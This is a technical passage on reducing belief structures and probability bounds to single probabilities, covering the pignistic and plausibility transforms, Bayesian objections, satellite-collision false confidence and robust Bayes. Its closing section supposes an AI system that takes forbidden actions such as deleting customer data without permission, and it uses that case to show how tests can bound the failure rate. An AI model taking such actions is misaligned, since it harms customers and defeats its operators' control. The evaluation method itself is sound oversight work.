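Smets argues for sharing the mass equally from a linearity axiom, which he illustrates with an example. Two friends toss a fair coin to decide which of them will visit you tonight. You can buy only one drink, coke, wine or beer, and you have some beliefs about what each friend would like. You could convert your beliefs about each friend into probabilities and average the two sets, or average the beliefs first and convert the result. Smets thinks both methods should give the same probabilities.

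He adds two axioms that he calls "hardly arguable". Relabelling the possibilities must not change their probabilities, and an impossible event must have a probability of zero. The formula follows in three steps:

1. Any Dempster-Shafer structure without mass on the empty set is a weighted average of simpler structures, each with all its mass on one focal element. By linearity, its probabilities are the same weighted average of theirs.
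2. In a structure with all its mass on one set, anything outside the set is impossible and gets zero.
3. Swapping two members of that set leaves the structure unchanged, so the members must have equal probabilities, 1/|A| each.

Linearity is convincing when the weights are known chances, as with the coin. If one friend certainly wants coke and the other wants either wine or beer, coke must get a probability of 0.5. But the axiom presupposes that every state of belief leads to one probability distribution. A cautious buyer who judges each option by its worst expected result doesn't use such a distribution and so has no reason to accept the axiom. In a later defence of the transformation, Smets (2005) argues that linearity is unavoidable if one accepts expected utility theory, the view that a rational person chooses the option with the best probability-weighted result. Bayesians and many users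 of bounds disagree about whether to accept that theory.

The equal split comes from the relabelling axiom, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. It applies Laplace's principle of insufficient reason inside each focal element instead of to the whole problem. This restriction helps, because the engineer's 0.5 for the pump stays with the pump. But when an input is a single interval, as for each barrier, there is only one focal element, and the formula gives the same uniform distribution as Laplace's principle.

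Smets's annotated list of publications, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, also includes a 1993 paper in which he claims that nobody can build a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against his model. Even if he is right, this only shows that the probabilities are consistent with each other, and they can still be far from the true frequency of harm.

### The order of the steps

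An analyst can apply the formula before or after the risk calculation, and the order can change the decision. If she applies it first, giving each barrier's failure probability a uniform distribution, and both the barriers and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the mean is 0.00075 and the chance of exceeding the limit of 0.001 is 26%. If she instead multiplies the intervals first and spreads the mass evenly over the result, from 0.0001 to 0.002, the mean is 0.00105 and the chance of exceeding the limit is 53%. Under a rule that compares the mean with the limit, the system complies only in the first case. The third barrier is worth $375 per demand in the first case and $525 in the second, so an operator who can buy it for $450 per demand would do so only in the second.

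The two results differ because a product near 0.002 requires both barriers to be near their worst, which is rare if each is uniform and their errors are independent. Given only the interval for the product, the formula treats values near 0.002 as no less likely than values near 0.0001. Dependence between the errors would not close the gap. With uniform inputs, the mean is highest when both values are always equally far up their ranges, and even then it is only 0.00085, which is less than 0.00105.

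Smets's separation of the two levels implies that the analyst should calculate with bounds and convert at the end. This keeps the bounds guaranteed until the last step. But it doesn't make 0.00105 a better estimate than 0.00075, because the evidence doesn't support an even spread over the product any more than it supports one over each barrier.

Other formulas have similar problems. Shahpari and Seyedin (2015), in *A Study on Properties of Dempster-Shafer Theory to Probability Theory Transformations*, compared nine ways of converting a Dempster-Shafer structure into probabilities. With all nine, the result can depend on whether the analyst converts before or after dropping a variable not needed for the decision. They proposed changes to two formulas so that the order doesn't affect the result.

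### The choice of scale and of possibilities

The result also depends on the scale, as it did for uniform distributions on the barrier intervals and on their logarithms. Taking reciprocals has a similar effect, as in Dezert's (2017) example of a quantity W known only to lie between 1 and 2. The chance that W exceeds 1.5 is one half if probability is spread evenly over W, but one third if it is spread evenly over 1/W.

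For the two barriers, an engineer might describe the result as a probability of harm between 0.0001 and 0.002, or as one harmful event in every 500 to 10,000 demands. The two descriptions contain the same information:

| What the analyst spreads evenly | Mean probability of harm | Chance of exceeding 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each barrier's failure probability | 0.00075 | 26% |
| The probability of harm | 0.00105 | 53% |
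| The logarithm of the probability of harm | 0.00063 | 23% |
| The number of demands per harmful event | 0.00032 | 5% |

The last three rows all convert after the calculation, so a fixed order of steps doesn't remove the problem.

When the possibilities form a list, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Smets imagines a guard in a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in one of two states, and the second means that circuit D is in one of three. Knowing nothing else, the guard gives each state of C a pignistic probability of 1/2 and each state of D a probability of 1/3. He then reads that C is in its first state exactly when D is in its first state. These two first states are therefore the same condition, but it has a probability of 1/2 when described by C and 1/3 when described by D.

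Smets accepts this result. His model requires equivalent statements to have equal belief, and here both have belief 0, but pignistic probabilities also depend on the "betting frame", the list of options on which somebody can place separate stakes. He argues that a Bayesian guard would be worse off, because the guard would have to change one of his two sets of probabilities with no basis for choosing which. This reply is fair if the decision itself determines the list, as when a maintenance crew can replace the pump, the valve or the sensor. In a safety assessment, however, whoever draws up the list of accident causes can raise or lower a probability by splitting one cause into two.

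The choice of betting frame also affects the probability of compliance. If the only bets are on "complies" and "violates", all the mass for the two-barrier system lies on the set containing both, and the formula gives each a probability of 50%, which nothing in the evidence supports.

Smets cites a proof by Wilson that the pignistic probabilities from all possible betting frames together make up the whole family of distributions between belief and plausibility. An analyst who can't justify one frame over the others therefore still has only the original bounds.

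### Balanced evidence and no evidence

Different states of knowledge can lead to the same probabilities. *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) compares three belief structures for three possible causes. The first puts a mass of 1 on the set of all three causes, which describes total ignorance. The second puts a mass of 1/3 on each cause, which describes evidence that the causes are equally likely. The third is halfway between, with 1/2 on the whole set and 1/6 on each cause. All three structures give each cause a pignistic probability of 1/3.

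This doesn't matter for a single bet at fixed odds, but it does if the decision maker can wait or pay for tests. If long records show that each cause accounts for a third of all shutdowns, another year of records will change little. If nobody has any records, the first few investigations could reveal that one cause accounts for nearly all shutdowns. The analyst can tell these cases apart only by keeping the original masses, because different masses can give the same probabilities. Dubois and colleagues found the least informative belief function that yields a given set of pignistic probabilities. This function is a cautious reconstruction and doesn't necessarily recover what the expert knew.

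### The plausibility transform

Cobb and Shenoy prefer a different formula, the plausibility transform. It takes the plausibility of each single possibility and rescales these values so that they add up to 1:

Pl_P(x) = Pl({x}) / (sum of the plausibilities of all single possibilities).

For the shutdown, the plausibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 give probabilities of 0.56 for the pump, 0.28 for the valve and 0.17 for the sensor.

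Their main argument is that the formula agrees with Dempster's rule. An analyst gets the same probabilities whether they transform each piece of evidence and combine the results with Bayes' rule, or combine the evidence with Dempster's rule and then transform it. The pignistic formula lacks this property. In an example they take from Delmotte and Smets, 30 sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven sensors each have a 99% chance of working, and ten of these report a friend. The other 19 each have a 90% chance of working, and 18 of them report a foe. A sensor that isn't working provides no information. Combining the reports with Dempster's rule makes a friend about 10 times as likely as a foe. Converting each report to pignistic probabilities and then combining them with Bayes' rule makes a foe about 11 times as likely as a friend.

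The reversal happens because the pignistic formula gives half of each sensor's unassigned mass to whatever the sensor reported. A 90% sensor's reading then counts as odds of 19 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and a 99% sensor's as 199 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. This nearly doubles the odds from each reading, which favors a foe because more readings point to one.

Smets responds that the analyst should combine the evidence first and convert only when a decision is due. This works for the sensors, since converting the combined structure also makes a friend about 10 times as likely. Cobb and Shenoy object that decisions and new evidence alternate in practice, so nobody can keep combining evidence separate from making decisions. But an analyst can store the original structure, update it when evidence arrives, and convert a copy for each decision.

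A worse defect for judging risks is that the plausibility transform can change a probability that is known exactly. A puzzle that Cobb and Shenoy take from Smets and Kennes shows this. A mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose an assassin. He sends Mary if it lands heads and either Peter or Paul if it lands tails, but nobody knows how he chooses between the two men. The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 each for Peter and Paul. The plausibility transform gives each of the three 1/3, because each has a plausibility of 0.5. But the belief that he sends Mary is also 0.5, so her probability is exactly 0.5, and the transform lowers it to 1/3.

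Someone who offered odds of 2 to 1 against Mary would lose money on average to anyone who knew about the coin. Cobb and Shenoy reply that someone using the pignistic probabilities can also lose, for example if the boss always prefers Peter to Paul. But that loss would come from an unknown preference, whereas the 2 to 1 odds contradict the known chance of the coin toss.

With many possibilities, the distortion can be much larger. Smets proposed a case with 70 hypotheses. The first has a mass of 0.30, the second has 0.01, and the set of all hypotheses except the first has 0.69. The first hypothesis has a pignistic probability of 30%, but the plausibility transform gives it only 0.6%, less than half of what it gives the second. Cobb and Shenoy defend this result by imagining 500 independent pieces of evidence like this one, which Dempster's rule would combine to make the second hypothesis almost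 certain. But a decision maker with only one such piece has little reason to act as if there were 500.

Cobb and Shenoy themselves say that the pignistic formula is the right one when belief and plausibility are bounds on an unknown probability, and that Dempster's rule is inappropriate in that case. Compliance judgments treat belief and plausibility as such bounds, so an analyst who must reduce them to one probability should use the pignistic formula.

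### Bounds on the expected loss

Often the analyst can keep the bounds and use them to bound the expected loss, without calculating a pignistic probability. The method is the same as for bounds on a mean, using the smallest and largest loss within each focal element. In the company with many plants, the average probability of harm lies between 0.000225 and 0.00105, so a third barrier in every plant would save between about $110 and $525 per demand (if all plants receive equally many demands). If the barrier's price is $600 per demand, the company shouldn't fit it everywhere, because the price exceeds the largest possible average saving.

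For the single system and a price of $450, the bounds on the saving are still $50 and $1,000, so the operator needs a rule for choosing. One rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. An operator who buys could waste up to $400 per demand, and one who doesn't could miss a net saving of up to $550, so the rule favours buying. With two options and a loss proportional to the probability of harm, this rule always amounts to comparing the price with the midpoint of the savings, here $525. Spreading the mass evenly over the probability of harm gives the same figure, but minimising regret doesn't require the operator to claim that all values in the range are equally likely.

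### When to reduce

Reducing a belief structure to one probability is defensible when someone has to choose now, the bounds don't determine which option is better, and the decision determines which possibilities to list or which scale to use. This is easiest to defend for moderate losses that recur often enough for the operator to notice and correct a mistake, and hardest for a rare catastrophe, where the first event may be the first sign that the number was wrong.

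Analysts should not use a pignistic probability to turn an undetermined verdict into a finding of compliance. The table above contains mean risks on both sides of the limit, so an analyst can get the verdict they want by choosing a row. If a regulation requires a comparison with the mean, as at the waste repository, the regulator should also specify the scale and the order of the steps before anyone sees the results.

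The analyst should report the original bounds beside the single number, along with the list or scale used, the order of the steps and the value at which the decision would change. In the barrier example, the third barrier pays for itself if the probability of harm is above 0.0009. The operator can then see that the bounds run from 0.0001 to 0.002, and that the barrier is worth buying under an even spread over the probability of harm but not under an even spread over each barrier's failure probability.

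## Bayesian objections and the replies

The operator who couldn't decide whether to pay $450 for a third barrier had this problem only because the evidence was expressed as bounds. A Bayesian analyst gives every unknown quantity a probability distribution at the start, updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive, and so always has one expected loss for each option. Many Bayesians think using bounds loses this advantage and brings no benefit in return, and several argued this in connection with Sandia's 2002 workshop.

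### Does anyone know only an interval?

An engineer puts barrier 1's failure probability between 0.01 and 0.04. If she means this literally, 0.041 is impossible, but 0.039 is as credible as 0.025. Few people can bound what they know so exactly. If she could choose between winning $100 if the true value is above 0.025 and winning $100 if it is below, she would probably prefer one, so she knows more than the interval expresses. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the Sandia problems don't resemble the information analysts can realistically get from experts. O'Hagan called problems that give only intervals "non-problems".

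Ferson and colleagues reply with cases where the evidence gives only an interval. A component works at one inspection and has failed by the next, so it broke sometime in between. A laboratory reports only that a concentration is below its detection limit. Nobody has studied a quantity, but physical laws restrict its range. A Bayesian can answer that a component with a constant failure rate is about equally likely to have broken at any time between the inspections. That is true, but the constant failure rate is extra knowledge about how the component wears. If a flood halfway through the period might have damaged the component, all times are no longer equally likely.

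O'Hagan also doubted that an engineer would know the shape of a distribution but have only intervals for its parameters. Ferson and colleagues consider this situation common. In nuclear risk analysis, for example, analysts often assume that a component's failure-free operating time follows a Weibull distribution, a standard shape for lifetimes, without knowing the distribution's parameters.

Ferson and colleagues also defend engineers who answer "I don't know". An analyst has good reason to keep asking, because the engineer may recall forgotten test results. Once there are no more results to recover, further questions produce only the engineer's beliefs, and Ferson and colleagues see no reason to assume that she has an unlimited supply of useful beliefs.

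Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) later conceded part of this. Experts usually state only a few percentiles or averages, which many distributions fit. Analysts usually fit a convenient type of distribution, which forces the expert's beliefs into that shape and ignores the alternatives. Oakley and O'Hagan instead use probabilities to describe the analyst's uncertainty about the expert's distribution too. Someone who prefers bounds would draw a p-box around all the distributions that fit.

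The p-box can be enough. Suppose the engineer adds that barrier 1's failure probability is as likely to be below 0.02 as above it. Below 0.02, the system meets the limit of 0.001 even if barrier 2 is at its worst value of 0.05. The chance of compliance is therefore at least 50%, whatever the type of distribution. Her interval's sharp edges need not be a problem either, because she can put a mass of 0.9 on the interval and 0.1 on the full range from 0 to 1. O'Hagan is right that analysts should ask for more than an interval, but their questions don't always produce a complete distribution.

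### What a lower probability commits someone to

Roger Cooke, who works on expert judgment, asked for operational definitions, which state what somebody would observe or do if a number were right. Probabilities have such definitions. If an expert is 90% sure of each of a hundred statements, an analyst can check whether about ninety turn out to be true. It is less clear what would show that a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9 were wrong.

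The statistician Dennis Lindley made a related argument from coherence, the requirement that a person's judgments fit together. Suppose experts receive a penalty for each statement, equal to the squared difference between the number they give and the truth value (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). An expert who knows nothing about a system's compliance gives a belief of 0 to both "complies" and "violates". One of these is true, so the total penalty is 1. A colleague who gives 0.5 to each receives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whichever is true, so the first expert is certain to do worse. Lindley showed in 1982 that under a wide class of penalties, people are certain to do worse than they could have unless they report probabilities or numbers that convert to probabilities.

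The philosopher and statistician Peter Walley interpreted probability bounds as betting prices. In his account, a person's lower probability for an event is the highest price at which she would buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and her upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. If a ticket pays $1 million when the next demand on the two-barrier system causes harm, an analyst with bounds of 0.0001 and 0.002 would buy it for up to $100, sell it for $2,000 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A Bayesian with a probability of 0.00075 would buy it below $750 and sell it above that price.

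Walley requires these prices to avoid a sure loss. Someone who pays $3,000 for the ticket on harm and $998,000 for a ticket on no harm spends $1,001,000 and gets back $1 million whatever happens. Walley also requires each price to take account of the others. An analyst who would sell the harm ticket for $2,000 is in effect willing to pay $998,000 for a ticket on no harm, so she can't consistently say that $990,000 is the most she would pay for it. Ordinary probability is the special case in which the buying and selling prices are equal. Avoiding a sure loss doesn't require them to be equal, so Walley's critics have to give another reason why everyone must name one price at which they would both buy and sell.

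Someone who reports a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 has predicted nothing, but Lindley's penalty scores the belief of 0 as a prediction that the statement is false. Bounds are still harder to score than probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no penalty expressed as a single number can give people a strict incentive to report their bounds honestly.

For judging compliance, bounds on a frequency also have a simpler meaning that involves no bets. If enough tests showed that barrier 1 fails on 6% of demands, the interval from 0.01 to 0.04 would be wrong.

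### The probability of a proof

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that belief functions mislead people who read them as probabilities. In his interpretation, the belief in a statement is the probability that the evidence proves it, which can differ greatly from the probability that it is true.

Suppose one of two pumps is defective, nobody knows which, and the crew tosses a fair coin to decide which pump to run tonight. The chance that they run the defective pump is 1/2, whichever pump it is. A Dempster-Shafer calculation puts a mass of 0.5 on "pump 1 runs" and 0.5 on "pump 2 runs", and leaves open which pump is defective. The belief that the defective pump runs is 0 because neither focal element guarantees it, and the plausibility is 1 because both allow it. If the crew then learned which pump was defective, the belief would rise to 0.5, whichever pump it was. Pearl objected that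 somebody who will be half sure whatever she learns should be half sure already.

The bounds of 0 and 1 are valid but much too wide, because multiplying masses assumes only random-set independence, which lets the location of the defect depend on the coin toss. If an analyst holds the location fixed, calculates the chance, and then repeats the calculation for the other location, the result is exactly 1/2 both times. The outer loop of nested sampling does the same for any fixed but unknown quantity.

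Pearl's warning also applies where belief is too high. In the army camp example, Dempster's rule of conditioning gave 2/3 instead of the correct lower bound of 1/2. Managers also need to know that belief in compliance is not the probability of compliance. When all the mass lies on a range that contains the limit, the verdict is undetermined and the belief in compliance is 0. A manager who takes this for a probability will think that the analyst has proved a violation.

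### Distributions over probabilities

A Bayesian can separate chance from lack of knowledge without bounds by putting a second-order distribution over barrier 1's failure probability, meaning a distribution over a quantity that is itself a probability. With a hierarchical model, the analyst can estimate this distribution from related cases. If a manufacturer has test records for 200 similar valves, the analyst can use them to estimate how failure probabilities vary from valve to valve, and treat the new valve as one more draw from the same population. If only one valve in a hundred has a failure probability close to 0.04, an interval up to 0.04 omits how rare such valves are.

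Where such records exist, the hierarchical model is the better choice. Without them, the analyst has to choose the second-order distribution. For the two barriers, an even spread over the failure probabilities gave a 26% chance of breaking the limit, and an even spread over their logarithms gave 11%. Adding a third level to weight the two scales doesn't solve the problem, because the weights are as arbitrary as the choice of scale. Equal weights give 18%.

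Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, find the same gap between theory and practice in psychology, where researchers often use default priors (a prior is the distribution an analyst starts with before seeing the data) and seldom explain how these relate to what they believe. Defenders say that some default priors perform well, that large samples make the prior unimportant, and that analysts can check whether other priors change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues answer that no default performs well everywhere and that many samples are small. Trying other priors can also be inconclusive, because someone can almost always find an extreme prior that overturns the result.

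### Lost information and open decisions

Bayesians also complain that bounds discard information, as in the chain of six uncertain factors, and then leave the decision to somebody else. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga strengthened the complaint about decisions with a pair of bets. Suppose an analyst has no idea whether a system complies, and her probability for compliance runs from 0 to 1. The first bet wins her $15 if the system complies and loses her $10 if it doesn't. The second wins her $15 if it doesn't comply and loses her $10 if it does. Either bet could have a negative expected value, so her bounds allow her to refuse both. But taking both guarantees her $5. A Bayesian never refuses both, because at least one has a positive expected value at any single probability.

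An analyst with bounds can avoid the mistake by evaluating the bets as a package, which is worth $5 whatever the probability. Similarly, two safety measures that protect against opposite errors in the same estimate can each look doubtful alone but be certain to be worthwhile together. The objection does show that people who use bounds can't safely make related decisions one at a time.

Experiments can partly settle whether bounds lead to better or worse decisions. In 2006, Aughenbaugh and Paredis ran a computer experiment in which a designer chose the dimensions of a pressure vessel, using either the best-fitting normal distribution or a p-box to describe the uncertainty. When the available information was very imprecise, the p-box designs had higher expected utility on average.

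A best-fit distribution can understate risk when there is little data. Suppose a designer measures the strength of three specimens from a normal population, fits a normal distribution and sets the load so that the fitted chance of failure is 0.1%. Averaged over all the samples the designer might have drawn, the true chance of failure is 5.8%. With 30 specimens it is 0.25%. The average exceeds 0.1% because the fitted distribution omits the designer's uncertainty about the mean and the spread, which is large with three specimens.

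However, a careful Bayesian wouldn't use the best fit either. With the standard default prior for a normal distribution, the designer would set the load about 26 sample standard deviations below the average strength instead of 3.1, and the average chance of failure would be exactly 0.001. Aughenbaugh and Paredis's experiment is good evidence against ignoring imprecision but much weaker evidence against Bayesian analysis, because it didn't compare the p-box with a Bayesian method that allowed for the small sample.

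### When worse tracking makes satellites look safer

A precise distribution can also make ignorance look like safety. Suppose an analyst spreads probability evenly over the logarithms of the two barrier intervals, which gives an 89% chance of compliance. She then learns that her evidence for barrier 1 was weaker than she thought, and that its failure probability could be as low as 0.0001, with the upper end still at 0.04. With the wider interval, the same method gives a 97.5% chance of compliance. She knows less than before, and the system looks safer. The upper bound on harm is still 0.002, so with bounds the verdict remains undetermined. (If the new doubt had extended the interval upwards, the calculated chance of compliance would have fallen.)

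Satellite operators have this problem in practice. When two objects are about to pass close to each other, tracking data give an estimate of their relative position with a known error. The operator centres a normal distribution on the estimate and calculates how much of it falls within the collision radius, the distance at which the two objects would touch. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, show that this is a Bayesian posterior probability only if the prior is uniform over the plane in which the objects pass. If the tracking error has a standard deviation σ in each direction and the collision radius R is much smaller than σ, the calculated probability is about

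(R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the estimated distance between the objects. For a large σ, the first factor shrinks towards zero. The distribution spreads over such a wide area that hardly any of it lies inside the small collision circle, even if the estimate points straight at the centre. Specialists call this probability dilution. It also works in reverse, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. As astronomers collect more observations of an approaching asteroid, the calculated probability of an impact can rise alarmingly before it falls.

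The estimated distance is also biased. Random errors push the estimated position away from the collision point more often than towards it, so the squared distance is too large by 2σ² on average. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity*, warn that the usual estimate of the collision probability can be badly biased. The uniform prior worsens the bias in distance by adding another 2σ² to the expected squared distance.

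Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects that were certain to collide head-on, with a collision radius of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 100 metres. In 2% of cases, the calculated probability was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing a close approach. An operator who assumed that the threshold was also the chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

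They prefer a test that starts from the hypothesis that the objects will collide and dismisses it only if the tracking data would then be very unlikely. Applying the formula above and this test to other tracking errors, each with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, gives these results:

| Tracking error σ | Highest possible collision probability | Head-on collisions missed | Alarms per collision | Alarms per collision with the test |
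| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 2% | 780 | 1,800 |
| 300 m | 0.0006 | 18% | 3,100 | 17,000 |
| 500 m | 0.0002 | 50% | 3,500 | 46,000 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 100% | 0 | 184,000 |

The last two columns assume that true positions are spread evenly over the plane. The test misses about one head-on collision in 10,000 at every level of tracking error. With a σ of 1,000 metres, the collision probability cannot reach the threshold, so the operator dismisses every approach, including every real collision. The test avoids this, but only by raising an alarm whenever the estimated distance is below 4.3 kilometres.

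Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson drew attention to this failure in 2019 and called it false confidence. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, confirmed it in a simplified simulation. They set the collision distance at 2.00 and the true distance at 1.99, so the satellites just collide, and simulated 100,000 measurements for each level of noise. As they added noise, the Bayesian probability of no collision rose. The formula implies that once the noise level σ exceeds about 6.2, the calculation gives a probability of safety above 95% for every possible measurement. Cunen and colleagues add that sophisticated operators know about the problem, and use a high collision probability as a warning without treating a low one as a guarantee of safety.

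### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson also proved that the problem isn't confined to satellites. It affects any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution for an unknown quantity. Whatever probability counts as confidence, say 95%, and whatever rate is chosen, say 99%, there is some false statement to which the method gives a probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of data sets. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains why. A false statement can cover many possibilities, all of them false. The data rule out none of them completely, so each keeps a little probability, and the sum can be large.

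One Bayesian reply is that the false confidence theorem is trivial. A commenter in *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong forum discussion, compares it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. The commenter also sees no paradox in the satellite example, because someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should give a collision a low probability, given how rare collisions are between any particular pair.

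The first part of this reply describes the proof accurately, since the proof can use just such a circle. But the theorem's defenders argue that false confidence also affects statements that aren't contrived. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) argues that the problem extends beyond extreme cases and very large sets. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) finds false confidence under a standard default prior for normal data, in a simulation with 1,000 data sets of 25 observations each. Cunen and colleagues expect the problem when the prior is vague and the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of the parameters. Distance is a non-linear function of position, and multiplying barrier failure probabilities also gives a non-linear function of those probabilities. In the satellite case, the small circle is the region in which the satellites hit each other, so it isn't a contrived choice.

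The commenter's second point is stronger. If true positions are spread evenly, about five of every 100,000 approaches with a σ of 1,000 metres and an estimate at the exact centre end in a collision, which matches the calculated probability of 0.00005. The calculation can therefore be right on average over all approaches and still miss every collision. Carpenter and colleagues find some support for the uniform prior when they restrict it to the region that operators screen.

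This also resolves an apparent disagreement about why Bayesian results can mislead. Liu and colleagues show that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over repeated use if parameters really arise from the chosen prior, and they attribute misleading results to a mismatch between the prior and how the parameters actually arise. *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023) attributes them to unjustified precision rather than a wrong prior. The two arguments concern different error rates. Liu and colleagues' guarantee averages over all true values that the prior could produce, whereas the theorem holds the true value fixed and varies only the data. A method with a correct prior can therefore be reliable on average and still be unreliable for a particular true value.

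Cunen and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses no prior, called a confidence distribution. It looks like a posterior, but its construction guarantees the right error rate over repeated data. With an estimated distance of 5.00 and a σ of 2.5, it gives the collision a confidence of 22%, while the Bayesian calculation gives just under 5%. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) accept in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this works for judging whether the distance is below a threshold, but they show that it fails for other statements. For example, when the true distance is 2, the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5.

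Their remedy is a belief function with nested focal elements. In the same example, it gives "no collision" a belief of 0.56 and a plausibility of 1, compared with a Bayesian probability of 0.95. This is the best argument for evidence theory in the dispute, because it guarantees an error rate for belief in a false statement. But bounds in general don't have this guarantee. Martin and colleagues cite a pair of lower and upper confidence distributions, similar to a p-box, that also suffers from false confidence, so the lower and upper curves have to come from a method with a proven error rate.

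According to *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024), Martin also showed that false confidence exposes people who use precise probabilities to a risk of losing money similar to the one Bayesians warn about in their betting argument.

### Sets of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis gives the two sides common ground. The analyst takes a set of priors that the evidence can't distinguish, updates each with Bayes' rule, and reports the lowest and highest results. A p-box is also a set of distributions, so robust Bayesian analysis and probability bounds use the same mathematics. If every prior in the set leads to the same verdict on the safety limit, the analyst doesn't have to choose one.

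In a paper in Muhanna and Mullen's *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Reliable Engineering Computing* (2008), Aughenbaugh and Herrmann compare updating reliability estimates with a precise prior and with imprecise probabilities. Barrier 1 can illustrate the difference. Suppose each prior is a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, and carries as much weight as 100 tests. A single prior has a mean of 0.025, and the set contains every mean from 0.01 to 0.04. After n tests with k failures, the expected failure probability is (100 × prior mean + k) / (100 + n):

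| Test results for barrier 1 | Single prior | Set of priors | Highest expected harm, with barrier 2 at 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tests | 0.025 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 6 failures in 400 tests | 0.017 | 0.014 to 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 150 failures in 10,000 tests | 0.0151 | 0.0150 to 0.0152 | 0.00076 |

After 400 tests, the expected probability of harm meets a limit of 0.001 under every prior in the set. By 10,000 tests, it hardly matters whether the analyst started with one prior or many, so the dispute matters most when data are scarce.

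The size of the set is still a choice. If each prior carried the weight of 1,000 tests, the 400 tests would leave a range of 0.011 to 0.033, and the system might again exceed the limit. If the set contained every possible distribution on the interval from 0.01 to 0.04, the tests would not narrow the range at all, because a prior with all its probability on 0.04 stays there whatever the data are. People who want to learn from data with Bayes' rule therefore can't start from complete ignorance within an interval. They have to exclude some priors, and critics can ask them to justify this just as they ask a Bayesian to justify a single prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method for judging reliability from tests, restricts the set to priors that satisfy a few claims an assessor is prepared to defend.

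Both sides accept the figures in the satellite table, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about values. With a σ of 1,000 metres, the probability of a collision is at most 0.00005, so a Bayesian who compares costs would move a satellite only if a collision cost at least 20,000 times as much as the manoeuvre. Someone who wants to catch nearly every real collision has to accept about 184,000 alarms for each one. The operator pays for the alarms, but debris from a collision endangers everyone else in orbit, so the operator and the others may reasonably want different rules.

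The same choice can be implicit in the design of a statistical test. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) use 76,225 real close approaches recorded by NASA to compare the collision probability with a test in which the approach is assumed safe until the data indicate otherwise. They warn that this assumption keeps false alarms rare but can understate the risk when the tracking is poor. Carpenter and colleagues instead start their test from the assumption of a collision, so anyone who wants to leave the satellite on its current course needs evidence against one.

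## Bounding an AI system's failure rate from tests

For barrier 1, which had 150 failures in 10,000 tests, the choice of prior mattered little. An AI system that has to be very reliable may pass all of its tests, and the claims an analyst can then make depend heavily on the method. Suppose a developer gives an AI system 10,000 tasks in which it could take a forbidden action, such as deleting a customer's data without permission, and it never does. The limit is one such failure in 10,000 tasks, or 0.0001.

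### What failure-free tests show

If the tests are independent and the system fails each with the same unknown probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, three times the allowed 0.0001, so the verdict is undetermined. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. To lower the upper limit to 0.0001, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,400 with one failure.

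Ten thousand tests could never have shown that the system met the limit, but they could have shown a violation, because a system at the limit produces four or more failures in fewer than 2% of such test runs.

The calculation also requires the 10,000 tests to be independent. Developers often write a few hundred scenarios and vary the wording of each. If the tests consist of 500 scenarios with 20 variants each, and the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 500, and the upper limit becomes 0.006.

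### The imprecise beta model

A Bayesian with a uniform prior expects a failure probability of 1/10,002 after these tests. If the analyst instead splits failures into "deletes data" and "leaks data" and spreads the prior evenly over the three outcomes, the expected probability of some failure is 2/10,003, about twice as high, from the same tests. Peter Walley objected to this dependence on how the analyst lists the outcomes. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, he proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids it. With only two outcomes, pass and fail, it is called the imprecise beta model.

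The model uses a set of beta priors, as in the robust analysis of barrier 1. All of them carry the same weight s, and their means cover everything between 0 and 1. After n tests with k failures, the expected failure probability lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

The upper bound is the failure rate the analyst would get by adding s imaginary tests that all failed. Before any tests, the bounds are 0 and 1. With s = 2, the 10,000 passes narrow them to 0 and 0.0002, so the upper bound is still twice the limit.

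Walley suggests a value of s between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). In this example, whether the system meets the limit depends on that choice. With s = 1, the upper bound is 1/10,001, just below the limit.

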